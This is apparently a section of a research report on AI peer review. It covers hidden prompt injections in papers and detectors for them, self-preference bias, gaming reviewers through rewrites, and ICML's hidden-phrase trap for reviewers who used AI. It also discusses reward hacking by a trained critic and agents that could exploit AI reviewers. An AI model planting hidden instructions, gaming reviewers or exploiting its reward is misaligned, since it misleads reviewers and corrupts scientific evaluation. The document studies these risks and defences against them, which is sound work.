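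Using one model call to find and delete the hidden instruction and another to score the cleaned paper worked better. If the scoring call never sees the instruction, it can't obey it or lower the score because of it. This version detected 97 attacks and left three papers with clearly inflated scores and none with clearly deflated ones.

Both versions were tested on instructions that weren't written to avoid detection. Zhou and colleagues also had a model write a new instruction for each paper with the aim of escaping notice, but they tested only the one-step defence against these. It caught 24 of 100. Thirty papers scored more than 1.5 points too high, and nine of them got a perfect 10.

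Zhao and colleagues built a detector that compares each passage of a paper with a list of known attacks, then asks a language model whether any close match is actually an instruction to the reviewer. The second step is needed because a paper about prompt injection may quote such instructions as examples. The detector caught about 93% of the injections in their text benchmark and raised no false alarms. It also caught all 17 of the papers on Lin's list whose source files were available, while GPT-4o, asked directly, caught 11. Those 17 are a fairly easy test because most of them repeat the same few sentences. The detector may miss a new instruction written by someone who knows which attacks it checks for.

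A builder can also have the reviewer read images of the pages instead of the text stored in the file. White text on a white page is then invisible to the model, as it is to people. This wouldn't stop altered figures or visible instructions.

Finding hidden text in a submission doesn't prove that the authors put it there. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes how the organisers of NeurIPS 2026 added hidden prompts to submissions. An investigator would need to compare the file under review with the one the authors uploaded.

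### Whether research agents do this

There seems to be no published case of a research agent putting hidden instructions in a paper without being told to. In the 2025 cases that have been publicly explained, a human author added them.

Models can probably already write hidden instructions that work. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek all did so when asked. But training can reinforce only behavior that the model already shows occasionally. Lyu and colleagues' experiments found a threshold of about two rewards per 256 answers. If that threshold applied here, and the reviewer obeyed every hidden instruction, the writer would have to include one in about 1 of 130 papers before training reinforced the behavior. A model that has never been asked to do this probably does it far less often, though its training data may include accounts of the 2025 episode.

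If only an AI reviewer reads an agent's drafts, the agent wouldn't need to hide the instruction. The instruction could be an ordinary sentence in the discussion section, where a check for invisible text would miss it.

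## Self-preference when writer and reviewer share a model family

A research agent may get a lenient review without hidden instructions if its reviewer runs on the same language model or a closely related one. Builders often use this setup because one model is simpler to run than two. For example, Goel and colleagues graded research plans with a frozen copy of the model that wrote them.

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own or its model family's output above equally good text from elsewhere. A high score from a related reviewer is not enough to show self-preference, because the reviewer may give every paper a high score, it may rate AI-style prose highly whichever model wrote it, or the paper may be better than the alternatives.

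### Crossing writers with reviewers

To rule out these explanations, an experimenter can take a writer and a reviewer from each of two model families, A and B, and have both reviewers score both writers' papers. If $S_{AB}$ is the average score that A's reviewer gives to B's papers, the average bonus for a reviewer's own family is

$$\text{bonus} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_{AA} - S_{AB}) + (S_{BB} - S_{BA})\right]$$

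If a reviewer scores all papers generously, or favors AI-style prose from both writers, the effect cancels out within each pair of round brackets. If A's papers are better, $S_{AA}$ and $S_{BA}$ both rise, but they have opposite signs in the formula, so the increases offset each other.

Suppose A's reviewer gives A's papers 7.0 and B's papers 6.5, while B's reviewer gives the same papers 5.6 and 5.1. Both reviewers score A's papers half a point higher, so the bonus is zero. If B's reviewer instead scored B's papers 0.2 points higher, the bonus would be 0.35.

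The formula assumes that both reviewers respond equally strongly to quality. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, show what happens when they don't. They analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, and used word frequencies to identify AI-assisted text. These are the average ratings for ICLR 2024 and 2025:

| | Review without detected AI help | AI-assisted review |
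|---|---|---|
| Paper without detected AI help | 5.12 | 5.37 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 |

AI-assisted reviews gave ordinary papers scores 0.25 points higher than reviews written without AI help, and gave AI-assisted papers scores 0.63 points higher. The difference of 0.38 is statistically significant. When Sharma and colleagues controlled for paper quality, they found that AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and that more of the AI-assisted papers were weak, which could explain the difference without favouritism. The table fits this explanation. Reviewers without AI help put the two groups of papers 0.97 points apart and AI-assisted reviewers put them 0.59 apart, as one would expect if AI-assisted reviewers used a narrower range of scores.

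The word-frequency method also can't identify which model family wrote a text, so this study tests for a preference for AI-assisted writing rather than self-preference. A better test is to have different models rewrite the same papers, so that the research stays constant.

### Recognizing and preferring one's own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) is the best-known evidence for self-preference. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose between two summaries of a news article, one by the model itself and one by another model or a person. For each pair of models, they measured the probability that each model chose its own summary over the other's. If both models judged by the same standards, the two probabilities would add up to 1, but the total was higher for every pair. This is a version of the crossed comparison, since it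 doesn't depend on which model writes better summaries.

The team also asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time, and the better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them. This relationship was linear, and models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, also fit it. When the team swapped the labels showing who had written each summary, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred the one labelled as their own, but only on one of the two news datasets.

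Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Their findings may also apply less to peer review, because an automated reviewer usually scores one paper at a time. When the models saw only one summary, all three became worse at recognizing their own, and Llama 2 gave similar scores to summaries from every source.

Later work suggests that much of the measured preference came from guessing. A model that can't answer a question is also likely to judge answers to it poorly, and may pick its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance of being the better choice, only 6.5 percentage points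 more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies, including the one on news summaries. On average, the judges' uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some judges still favoured themselves substantially. On a benchmark of chat answers, the remaining bias was 22.9 points for Gemma 2 9B. Among the Qwen 2.5 models tested, it was roughly zero for the three smallest and 11.9 points for the largest, the 32-billion-parameter model. This is a little worrying for peer review because builders tend to use large models.

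The evidence on model families is thinner. *Play Favorites* (2025), which uses a statistical model to separate bias from quality, found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their own family. Judges' bias toward their own outputs was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, near zero for some older Claude models and negative for Llama 3 8B. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that can process images, found a positive bias in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen models. Six would be expected by chance, so this is only suggestive.

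### AI-written papers against human ones

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested reviewers on complete papers. They took 100 human papers submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics, and had DeepSeek models write a matching paper from each one's keywords, with R1 supplying the ideas and V3 the text. The system predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. To keep exaggerated results from giving it an advantage, the team capped each predicted improvement at the improvement reported in the matching human paper.

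Three models then reviewed all the papers. Each model played every role in a simulated conference, including three reviewers, the authors writing a rebuttal, and an area chair.

| Reviewer | Human papers | DeepSeek papers | Difference | Acceptance, human and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 0.33 | 47% and 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 0.17 | 49% and 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 0.14 | 47% and 71% |

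All three reviewers scored the DeepSeek papers higher, but there is little sign of self-preference. DeepSeek's reviewer favoured them by 0.17 points, less than the other two reviewers' average of 0.24. DeepSeek is the only AI writer in the study, so its papers can't be compared with another model's. The study shows that a reviewer from an unrelated family can favour AI-written papers at least as much as one from the writer's own family.

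A preference for AI-style prose could explain the higher scores. When a language model polished 40% of the text of human papers, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. But the DeepSeek papers might also have been better written or had more appealing ideas. To check, the team gave the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps in DeepSeek's favour to 13 people with graduate training in computer science, without saying who had written which paper. These readers preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the DeepSeek paper in 33.3%.

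This check is weaker evidence that AI reviewers and people disagree than the team suggests. With two judgements per pair, the percentages correspond to 17 votes against 10, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The team also chose the pairs where the AI reviewers favoured DeepSeek most, which are the pairs where those reviewers were most likely to be wrong. A random sample might have shown more agreement.

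### Rewrites by GPT and Claude

Laundering raised papers' scores more with GPT reviewers than with other reviewers, which Baumann and colleagues call consistent with self-preference. But both models that rewrote the papers were GPT models, so the results can't rule out that GPT reviewers respond more strongly to any rewrite. Testing this would require rewrites by Claude or another model family.

Li and colleagues included such rewrites in their study of rhetoric, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the same papers. The table shows the average change in score across the standard and strict prompts when a writer made all six favourable changes at once.

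| Reviewer | GPT-5.5's rewrites | Opus 4.8's rewrites | Opus's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.18 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.20 | +0.65 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.12 | +0.19 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +0.03 | +0.47 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +0.06 | +0.40 | 0.34 |

Every reviewer scored Opus's rewrites higher than GPT-5.5's, including GPT-5.5 itself, which gave its own rewrites almost no gain. The gap averaged 0.31 points for the two GPT reviewers and was also 0.31 for Claude Sonnet 5, so the own-family bonus is zero. The gap was slightly larger, at 0.39 points, for Gemini and Qwen, which belong to neither writer's family.

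In the column for GPT-5.5's rewrites, both GPT reviewers responded more favourably than Claude did, which resembles the laundering result. This isn't evidence of self-preference, because in the other column GPT-5 mini also responded much more favourably than Claude Sonnet 5 did to Opus's rewrites.

This is the best test of self-preference in paper reviewing so far, and it finds none. It could still have missed a small bonus, because most versions got only one review from each reviewer under each prompt. People also did the underlying research, so rewriting the papers can't test whether a reviewer might favour its own family's ideas or choice of experiments.

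### Whether score gains carry over to other reviewers

Yang and colleagues also tested whether papers repackaged for one reviewer would fool another. In the table, each row is a model that rewrote papers using its own reviews, and each column is a model that scored the rewritten papers.

| Writer | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 | Gain with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.27 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
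| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.93 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

All the gains are positive, so an author can benefit without knowing which model will review the paper. For Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, the bonus formula gives 0.60 points, which would be a large own-family effect. The team considers the matched models' advantage consistent with self-preference.

However, each writer had revised its papers to raise their scores from a reviewer running on the same model. The 0.60 points therefore include whatever the writer learned about that reviewer's preferences, plus some luck from keeping the highest-scoring version. Separating these effects would require, for example, having Claude revise papers using GPT's reviews.

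Sonnet 4.5 scored Sonnet 4's papers 0.94 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, although neither writer had seen Sonnet 4.5's reviews. This might be favouritism towards its own model family, but Sonnet 4 had revised its papers to score well with a reviewer that probably judges papers much as Sonnet 4.5 does. The sample also seems to have been very small, since every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/15, which is what five papers with three reviews each would produce.

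### Shared blind spots

A reviewer can be bad at checking a related model's papers even if it has no preference for them. If the writer and reviewer learned the same misconception about a statistical test, the writer will misuse the test and the reviewer will miss the mistake. The reviewer would also miss it in a human-written paper, but people might make that mistake less often.

Suppose a writer makes a statistical error in 20% of its papers and a citation error in 5%. A related reviewer misses 80% of statistical errors and 20% of citation errors, while an unrelated reviewer misses 20% of statistical errors and 80% of citation errors. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both errors, each reviewer would catch half. But in this writer's papers, the related reviewer would miss an average of 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.17 errors per paper, while the unrelated one would miss 0.08.

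The overlap between the errors a writer makes and the errors a related reviewer misses is unknown. Roytburg and colleagues note that in many earlier studies, models that were better at a task were also better at judging answers to it, which suggests that models struggle to spot the kinds of mistakes they make. Their correction therefore does little to reassure someone building a research agent, because a reviewer that accepts a wrong result out of confusion does the same damage as one that favours its own text.

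### What adding reviewers can achieve

An obvious remedy is to average several reviewers' scores, but this works only as far as their errors differ. Suppose each reviewer's error has variance $v$, measured relative to the variance of quality, and any two reviewers' errors have correlation $c$. The average score of $n$ reviewers then has an error variance of

$$v\left(c + \frac{1-c}{n}\right)$$

More reviewers shrink the second term, but the first stays the same. If one reviewer's score has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, $v$ is 3, and the correlation between the average score and quality is:

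| Reviewers | Independent errors ($c = 0$) | Partly shared errors ($c = 0.3$) | Almost identical errors ($c = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

When reviewers partly share errors, even an unlimited number of them do only slightly better than three independent ones. The column for partly shared errors may be roughly right for models from different companies. If GPT-5.1 and Claude each had a correlation of 0.5 with quality, an error correlation of about 0.3 would produce the 0.49 correlation that Baumann and colleagues found between the two models' scores.

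The last column is closer to running one model several times. In the repackaging study, Claude Sonnet 4's scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of only 0.28 points, compared with about one point between papers. Under the same assumption about quality, that implies an error correlation of about 0.9, so five reviews from the same model add very little to one.

The table also holds only if nobody is optimizing for the average score. A writer trained on that score gains little from fooling one reviewer and more from a mistake that all the reviewers make, so training would favour papers that exploit shared errors.

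*LLM-REVal* found an apparent bias shared by models from three companies. It paired papers about the failures, risks or limitations of AI models with papers that proposed new methods and had the same human score. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored the papers about limitations 0.475 points lower on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.313 lower. Averaging the three models' scores would leave most of this penalty in place, so an agent rewarded for the average would have a reason to avoid reporting that a method fails.

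Human reviewers' errors seem to overlap less with those of AI models. When Baumann and colleagues combined human and AI scores for ICLR papers that had both kinds of review, the AUC for predicting acceptance rose to 0.884, from 0.822 for human scores alone. Part of the improvement comes from averaging more reviews, and the AI reviews may have influenced the area chairs, who read both kinds before deciding. Still, adding the less accurate AI scores would be unlikely to improve the prediction if they mostly repeated the human reviewers' mistakes.

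## Conference experiments with AI reviewing and rules against manipulation

Human and AI reviewers seem to make different mistakes, which is an argument for using both. Machine learning conferences have tried several ways of combining them since 2024. In some of these experiments the AI only commented on human reviews, while in one it decided which papers a human expert would read. An author can gain more by writing for an AI reviewer when its verdict counts for more.

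### Feedback on human reviews at ICLR 2025

At ICLR 2025, human reviewers wrote the reviews and chose the scores, and an AI system suggested improvements to the text. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which checked reviews for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 drafted comments independently, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty ones, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. The system received the paper and the review but not the scores. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs saw its comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

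The team randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which the system would comment on none, half or all of a paper's reviews. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The first figure leaves out another 3,521 reviews that were assigned to the feedback group but received no feedback, mostly because the system found nothing to improve. The control group still includes equally good reviews, so the two rates aren't quite comparable. Even if reviewers updated none of those 3,521, the rate for the whole feedback group would be 22.4%, so the feedback still raised the rate by about 13 percentage points.

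How much the reviews improved is less clear. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. But the sample came from reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Most reviewers who got feedback changed nothing, and reviewers adopted only about 18% of the suggestions overall.

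The feedback had no significant effect on average scores or on acceptance, which was 32.3% for papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% for papers with none. An author therefore had almost nothing to gain from gaming the system. In principle, a paper that anticipated every likely objection could have led the system to point out to a reviewer that the paper already answered theirs, but the system rarely made such comments because it had to be certain of the reviewer's mistake and quote the passage that proved it.

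### AI reviews beside human ones at AAAI-26

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave AI a larger part at its 2026 conference, AAAI-26. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The AI review gave no score or recommendation and didn't replace a human reviewer. Senior committee members could read it when deciding which papers would go on to a second round.

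The system worked in several stages, whereas most automated reviewers use a single prompt. It examined a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate passes. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticized it and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

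To test the system, the team had a language model plant 783 flaws in papers from the previous year's conference, one flaw per copy. The full system's reviews mentioned 64% of them, while reviews from a single prompt mentioned 43%. These figures measure only detection, and a longer review has more chances to mention the planted flaw. The system also left out some flaws it had found. Its pass devoted to significance caught 53% of the significance flaws, but the finished reviews mentioned only 45%.

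The organisers then surveyed authors and committee members, who rated reviews on nine criteria using a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six. Their largest leads were for finding technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). On the other three, respondents found AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions.

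The survey probably makes the AI reviews look better than they are relative to human reviews. Committee members supplied 71% of the 2,009 ratings of AI reviews, while authors supplied 65% of the 3,825 ratings of human reviews. Authors have more reason to resent a human review, because it comes with a score that can get their paper rejected. The AI reviews' lead over human reviews was indeed larger among authors than among committee members. Participation was also voluntary, and the 575 author ratings of AI reviews cover at most 2.5% of the papers.

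It is unknown whether the AI reviews changed any decisions, because every paper received one, leaving no control group. Only 13.8% of committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. About half said it had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. Adding assertive claims of novelty is also among the rewrites that raise AI scores most, so it would be easy to sway a committee that trusted the AI's judgment of novelty.

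Some respondents worried that authors would start writing for the AI instead of for science. Authors had little opportunity to do this at AAAI-26, since they received only one AI review, without a score, after they had submitted. They would have more opportunity in a second round with the same system, because Biswas and colleagues published details of their prompts. Authors could use these to build something close to the official reviewer and test drafts on it for about a dollar each.

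### AI authors and AI reviewers at Agents4Science

Agents4Science, a one-day online conference in October 2025, gave AI reviewers the power to reject papers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Every paper needed an AI system as first author, though people could be co-authors. Of 315 submissions, 253 were complete, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored these from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who didn't see the AI reviews. The organisers weighed both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

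| Reviewer | Average score given | Average distance from the human expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

All three models used the same prompt, which the organisers had tuned on old ICLR papers to align the AI scores with human ones. Gemini's scores still differed from the experts' by an average of 2.73 points on a scale whose ends are five points apart. It called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its authors had reported only their favourable results. Gemini's high scores also made it easier for papers to pass the fixed threshold of 4.0. The average paper scored 3.2 across all three models, but would have scored about 2.7 with GPT-5 and Claude alone.

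The AI scores eliminated 174 papers without an expert review. Some of these may have been better than papers that passed, but the experts read only those that passed, so the published results can't show how often the filter was wrong. Sending the experts 20 randomly chosen eliminated papers would have given at least a rough estimate.

The organisers also ran two checks independent of the reviewers' judgement. One searched the web for every cited work and flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in 56% of the complete submissions. The other looked for text addressed to the AI reviewers and found it in two papers, neither of which the conference accepted. Bianchi and colleagues don't report whether the hidden text raised those papers' scores.

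Papers whose authors credited AI with at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better work tended to involve people more, but 14.9% is only about seven papers, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Undeclared AI reviews

Many reviewers use AI outside official experiments. Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, ran a commercial detector on 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. After subtracting the detector's false-alarm rate on reviews from before ChatGPT, they estimated that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews. About half of the submissions had at least one review that the detector flagged.

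Two years later, a different detector classed 21% of ICLR reviews as fully AI-generated. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) also reports that more than half of the reviews contained some sign of AI use, and that a similar test labelled nearly all reviews from 2022 as fully human. The 2022 result makes the 21% fairly credible as an overall figure, but it doesn't show that the detector is reliable enough to accuse a particular reviewer. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, 2026) emphasizes how hard it is to identify AI text in a single review. Not all of these reviewers broke the rules, because ICLR allowed them to use AI in 2026 if they disclosed it.

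Russo Latona and colleagues also found that AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on average than other reviews of the same paper. The gap was largest, at 0.45 points, when another human reviewer had given the paper a 1. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that AI-assisted reviews are especially lenient towards weak papers.

They estimated the effect on acceptance by matching each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had none. Both papers had the same number of reviews and the same scores, except that the score from the AI-assisted review could differ from the human score in its place. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted 8 could be matched with one whose human scores were 5, 6 and 7. The papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, whose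 shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points on top of an acceptance rate of 73.6%.

The borderline figure is very uncertain. Its p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% range of roughly 0.6 to 9 points, and it is the most striking result from the seven score bands that the team examined separately. Reviewers also choose whether to use AI, and those who do may already be more lenient or less expert. The study therefore estimates the effect of getting a reviewer who uses AI, which may differ from the effect of the AI itself.

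Reviewers' undeclared use of AI matters for gaming even if it doesn't change average scores, because an author who rewrites a paper to score well with an AI reviewer has a good chance of getting one, whatever the conference's official policy.

### How ICML caught reviewers in 2026

ICML tried to accommodate both sides with two policies. Policy A banned language models at every stage of reviewing, though ICML's *LLM Policy* made an exception for inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and related work and to polish their reviews. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors could insist on Policy A for their papers only if they were willing to follow it as reviewers. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had agreed to either policy.

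The organisers then hid an instruction in every paper they sent out for review. It told any language model reading the file to include two particular phrases in its review. Agarwal and colleagues explain that they drew the two phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000, which gives

$$\binom{170{,}000}{2} = \frac{170{,}000 \times 169{,}999}{2} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{10}$$

possible pairs. A person might well use a few phrases from the list by chance, but would be very unlikely to use both of the ones hidden in that paper. If a human-written review happened to contain ten phrases from the list, it would contain 45 pairs, and the chance that one of them was the right pair would be about 3 in a billion. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. Someone also checked every flagged review by hand, in case the reviewer had noticed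 the hidden text and was merely reporting it.

This is much stronger evidence than an AI-text detector's result because it doesn't depend on how the review is written. The method caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI.

ICML desk-rejected (rejected without a full review) 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. Library Learning Space (2026) explains that ICML requires nearly every paper to have a reciprocal reviewer, an author who reviews other submissions. If that person broke Policy A while reviewing someone else's paper, ICML rejected the paper they were responsible for. The 497 papers had 398 reciprocal reviewers between them, so some must have been responsible for more than one. The other 108 people caught weren't reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so their violations led to no rejections.

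A rejected paper could therefore have been sound and written entirely by people, and its other authors may have done nothing wrong. That is harsh on them, but reciprocal reviewers would have less reason to follow the rules if they had nothing to lose. ICML also deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews contained the hidden phrases. Agarwal and colleagues stress that they were judging only whether reviewers had kept their word, not the quality of the reviews.

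The 795 reviews are a minimum count of violations. In trials before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could avoid detection by removing the instruction or rewriting the model's text. The method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The organisers think they caught only the most careless cases, in which someone gave the file to a model and pasted in the result. The 795 are about 1% of all ICML reviews, but this doesn't mean that AI use was far rarer than at ICLR, because reviews under Policy B couldn't count as violations.

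Baumann and colleagues' claim that a policy like ICML's is impossible to enforce is too strong for 2026, but it may turn out to be right. The method for catching dishonest reviewers relies on models following hidden instructions, the same weakness that authors exploited in 2025. As developers train models to ignore such instructions, dishonest authors will have more trouble manipulating AI reviewers, but the same training will make dishonest reviewers harder for conferences to catch.

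### What the rules forbid

Conferences now have explicit rules against hidden instructions. ICML's 2026 call for papers allows authors to use language models for writing and research but forbids prompt injection and punishes it with desk rejection. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* adds that offenders may face further sanctions. ICML also keeps a list of their names, which other conferences and journals can ask to see.

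The NeurIPS (2026) handbook prohibits prompt injections and "other attempts to manipulate reviewing". Penalties for breaking the NeurIPS code of ethics include removing a paper from the reviewing system, revoking its publication and informing the authors' home institutions. Baumann and colleagues report that most conferences forbid hidden instructions and desk-reject papers that contain them, though the only rule they quote is ICML's.

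ICLR's 2026 policy also requires authors to disclose their use of language models, and ICLR desk-rejects papers whose authors relied extensively on AI without disclosing it. The policy forbids misleading claims, fabricated data and misrepresented results, whether or not the authors used AI.

None of these rules specifically covers revisions that change only a paper's presentation. Baumann and colleagues point out that authors can launder a paper without violating any current policy and can even openly acknowledge that AI improved their writing. This is true if an author discloses the use of AI and changes only the wording, for example by emphasizing the strongest true result and dropping a few hedges. But the ablation study that their launderer invented would violate ICLR's ban on fabrication, and an unchecked claim to be "the first" might count as misleading.

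In its handbook, NeurIPS calls writing a paper to please an AI reviewer a "gray zone" and doesn't forbid it, though its ban on other attempts at manipulation might cover the practice if taken literally. NeurIPS tells reviewers who may use AI to bear in mind that authors could have optimized their text for it, partly so that authors who wrote for people aren't disadvantaged.

Reviewers can't do much with this warning because an optimized paper looks like any other well-presented paper. A reviewer who marks down confident prose will also penalize authors who write that way without trying to game the review.

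A stricter rule would be hard to write. Two authors could submit the same abstract, one after taking a colleague's advice and the other after testing 20 versions on an AI reviewer. A rule that treated them differently would have to depend on how they wrote it, which a conference can't see.

### The 2026 experiments at NeurIPS and EMNLP

NeurIPS, which received more than 40,000 submissions in 2026 according to Hatzel and colleagues, is testing AI assistance for reviewers in a randomized experiment. For each paper, NeurIPS assigns a participating reviewer to one of three conditions: no AI, free use of a language model inside the reviewing site, or the same tool with structured guidance. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing the condition. The organisers log everything reviewers type and all of the model's answers. Reviewers may not use any other model.

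This design can test whether access to AI changes the reviews people write, which AAAI-26 couldn't. The sample may not be fully representative, because both reviewers and authors have to consent, and authors who expect an AI to favor their paper may be more willing to agree.

A second study concerns EMNLP, a major language technology conference. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026) describes a survey comparing the usefulness and factual accuracy of reviews written by different AI tools. Neither experiment's results seem to be published yet.

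Neither plan tests for gaming. Reviewers at NeurIPS will see only the submitted version of each paper, so even a clear improvement in the reviews wouldn't show whether authors gain by rewriting their papers for an AI. The organisers could test this by giving some reviewers the original version of a paper and others a rewritten one, with the authors' consent.

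## The argument against a fully automated loop, and the proposed safeguards

People make the decisions in the NeurIPS and EMNLP experiments, but a research agent can also run in a *closed loop*, where AI reviewers score AI-written papers and the scores guide the next papers, with no human or other outside check. The argument against such a loop has four premises, and experiments support some of them much better than others.

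| Premise | What experiments have measured | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| The score tracks quality imperfectly | Weak agreement with human scores, and many missed errors | How closely any score follows quality itself |
| Optimization finds the gaps | Higher scores after rewriting, with the data unchanged | Whether long training on a score makes papers worse |
| No independent check catches the result | Invented results that pass reviewers who see only the manuscript | How many flawed papers would survive later use by other researchers |
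| The papers and reviews shape later writers and reviewers | AI text in the reviews that teams train on | Whether errors build up from one generation to the next |

The premises imply that nobody inside the loop could tell whether quality was rising. This is a serious problem, because a rising score is the main evidence a builder would have that the system works. The premises don't support the usual, stronger conclusion that scores rise while quality does not. If the reviewer's errors are well behaved, quality keeps rising too, but much more slowly than the score.

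### Reviewers that look for evidence

Yamada and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 69% for their AI reviewer and 66% for a second human committee, so AI reviewers may be no worse than what conferences already use. This is a reasonable defence of using them on ordinary submissions, where a committee scores each paper once or twice and nobody trains the authors on the scores. The same error rate can do much more damage when an AI agent has thousands of attempts at finding the reviewer's errors.

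Several teams have therefore tried to build reviewers with fewer gaps. Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, dropped the overall score and trained a small model to list concerns about whether a paper's claims hold up. They count a concern as good if its premises are correct and it casts at least moderate doubt on a main claim or the central evidence for it. Precision $P$ is the share of the model's concerns that are good. Recall $R$ is the share of the known good concerns about a paper that the model raises. The training reward combines them:

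$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The reward is high only if both of its parts are high, so the model gains little from listing every conceivable objection or from making a single safe one.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCritic, 4 billion parameters | 47.4% | 51.4% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0% | 55.2% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 73.8% | 39.1% |

(The figures are averages over 100 papers, so the last column doesn't follow exactly from the other two.)

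PaperCritic performs better overall because it makes fewer bad objections. But Claude Opus 5 raised nearly three quarters of the known concerns, while PaperCritic raised only half, so a builder who mainly fears missing a fatal flaw might well prefer Opus.

The result also depends heavily on one model. GPT-5.4 judged which concerns in the dataset were good, served as the teacher for the part of the reward that checks soundness, and graded the final test. PaperCritic still led when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the grader, but GPT-5.4 had still chosen the reference concerns. Seven researchers each compared a PaperCritic review with a DeepSeek one, and five preferred PaperCritic's, which could easily be due to chance.

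In one of the team's control experiments, a reviewer learned to exploit its own reward. Without the part of the reward that checks soundness, precision fell to 13.1% while recall stayed at 53.0%, so the model had learned to raise many objections with little regard for whether they were true. Without the part that rewards coverage, precision rose to 65.0% and recall fell to 10.3%. Training a reviewer also means optimizing a proxy, so the reviewer can have gaps for the same reason a trained writer does.

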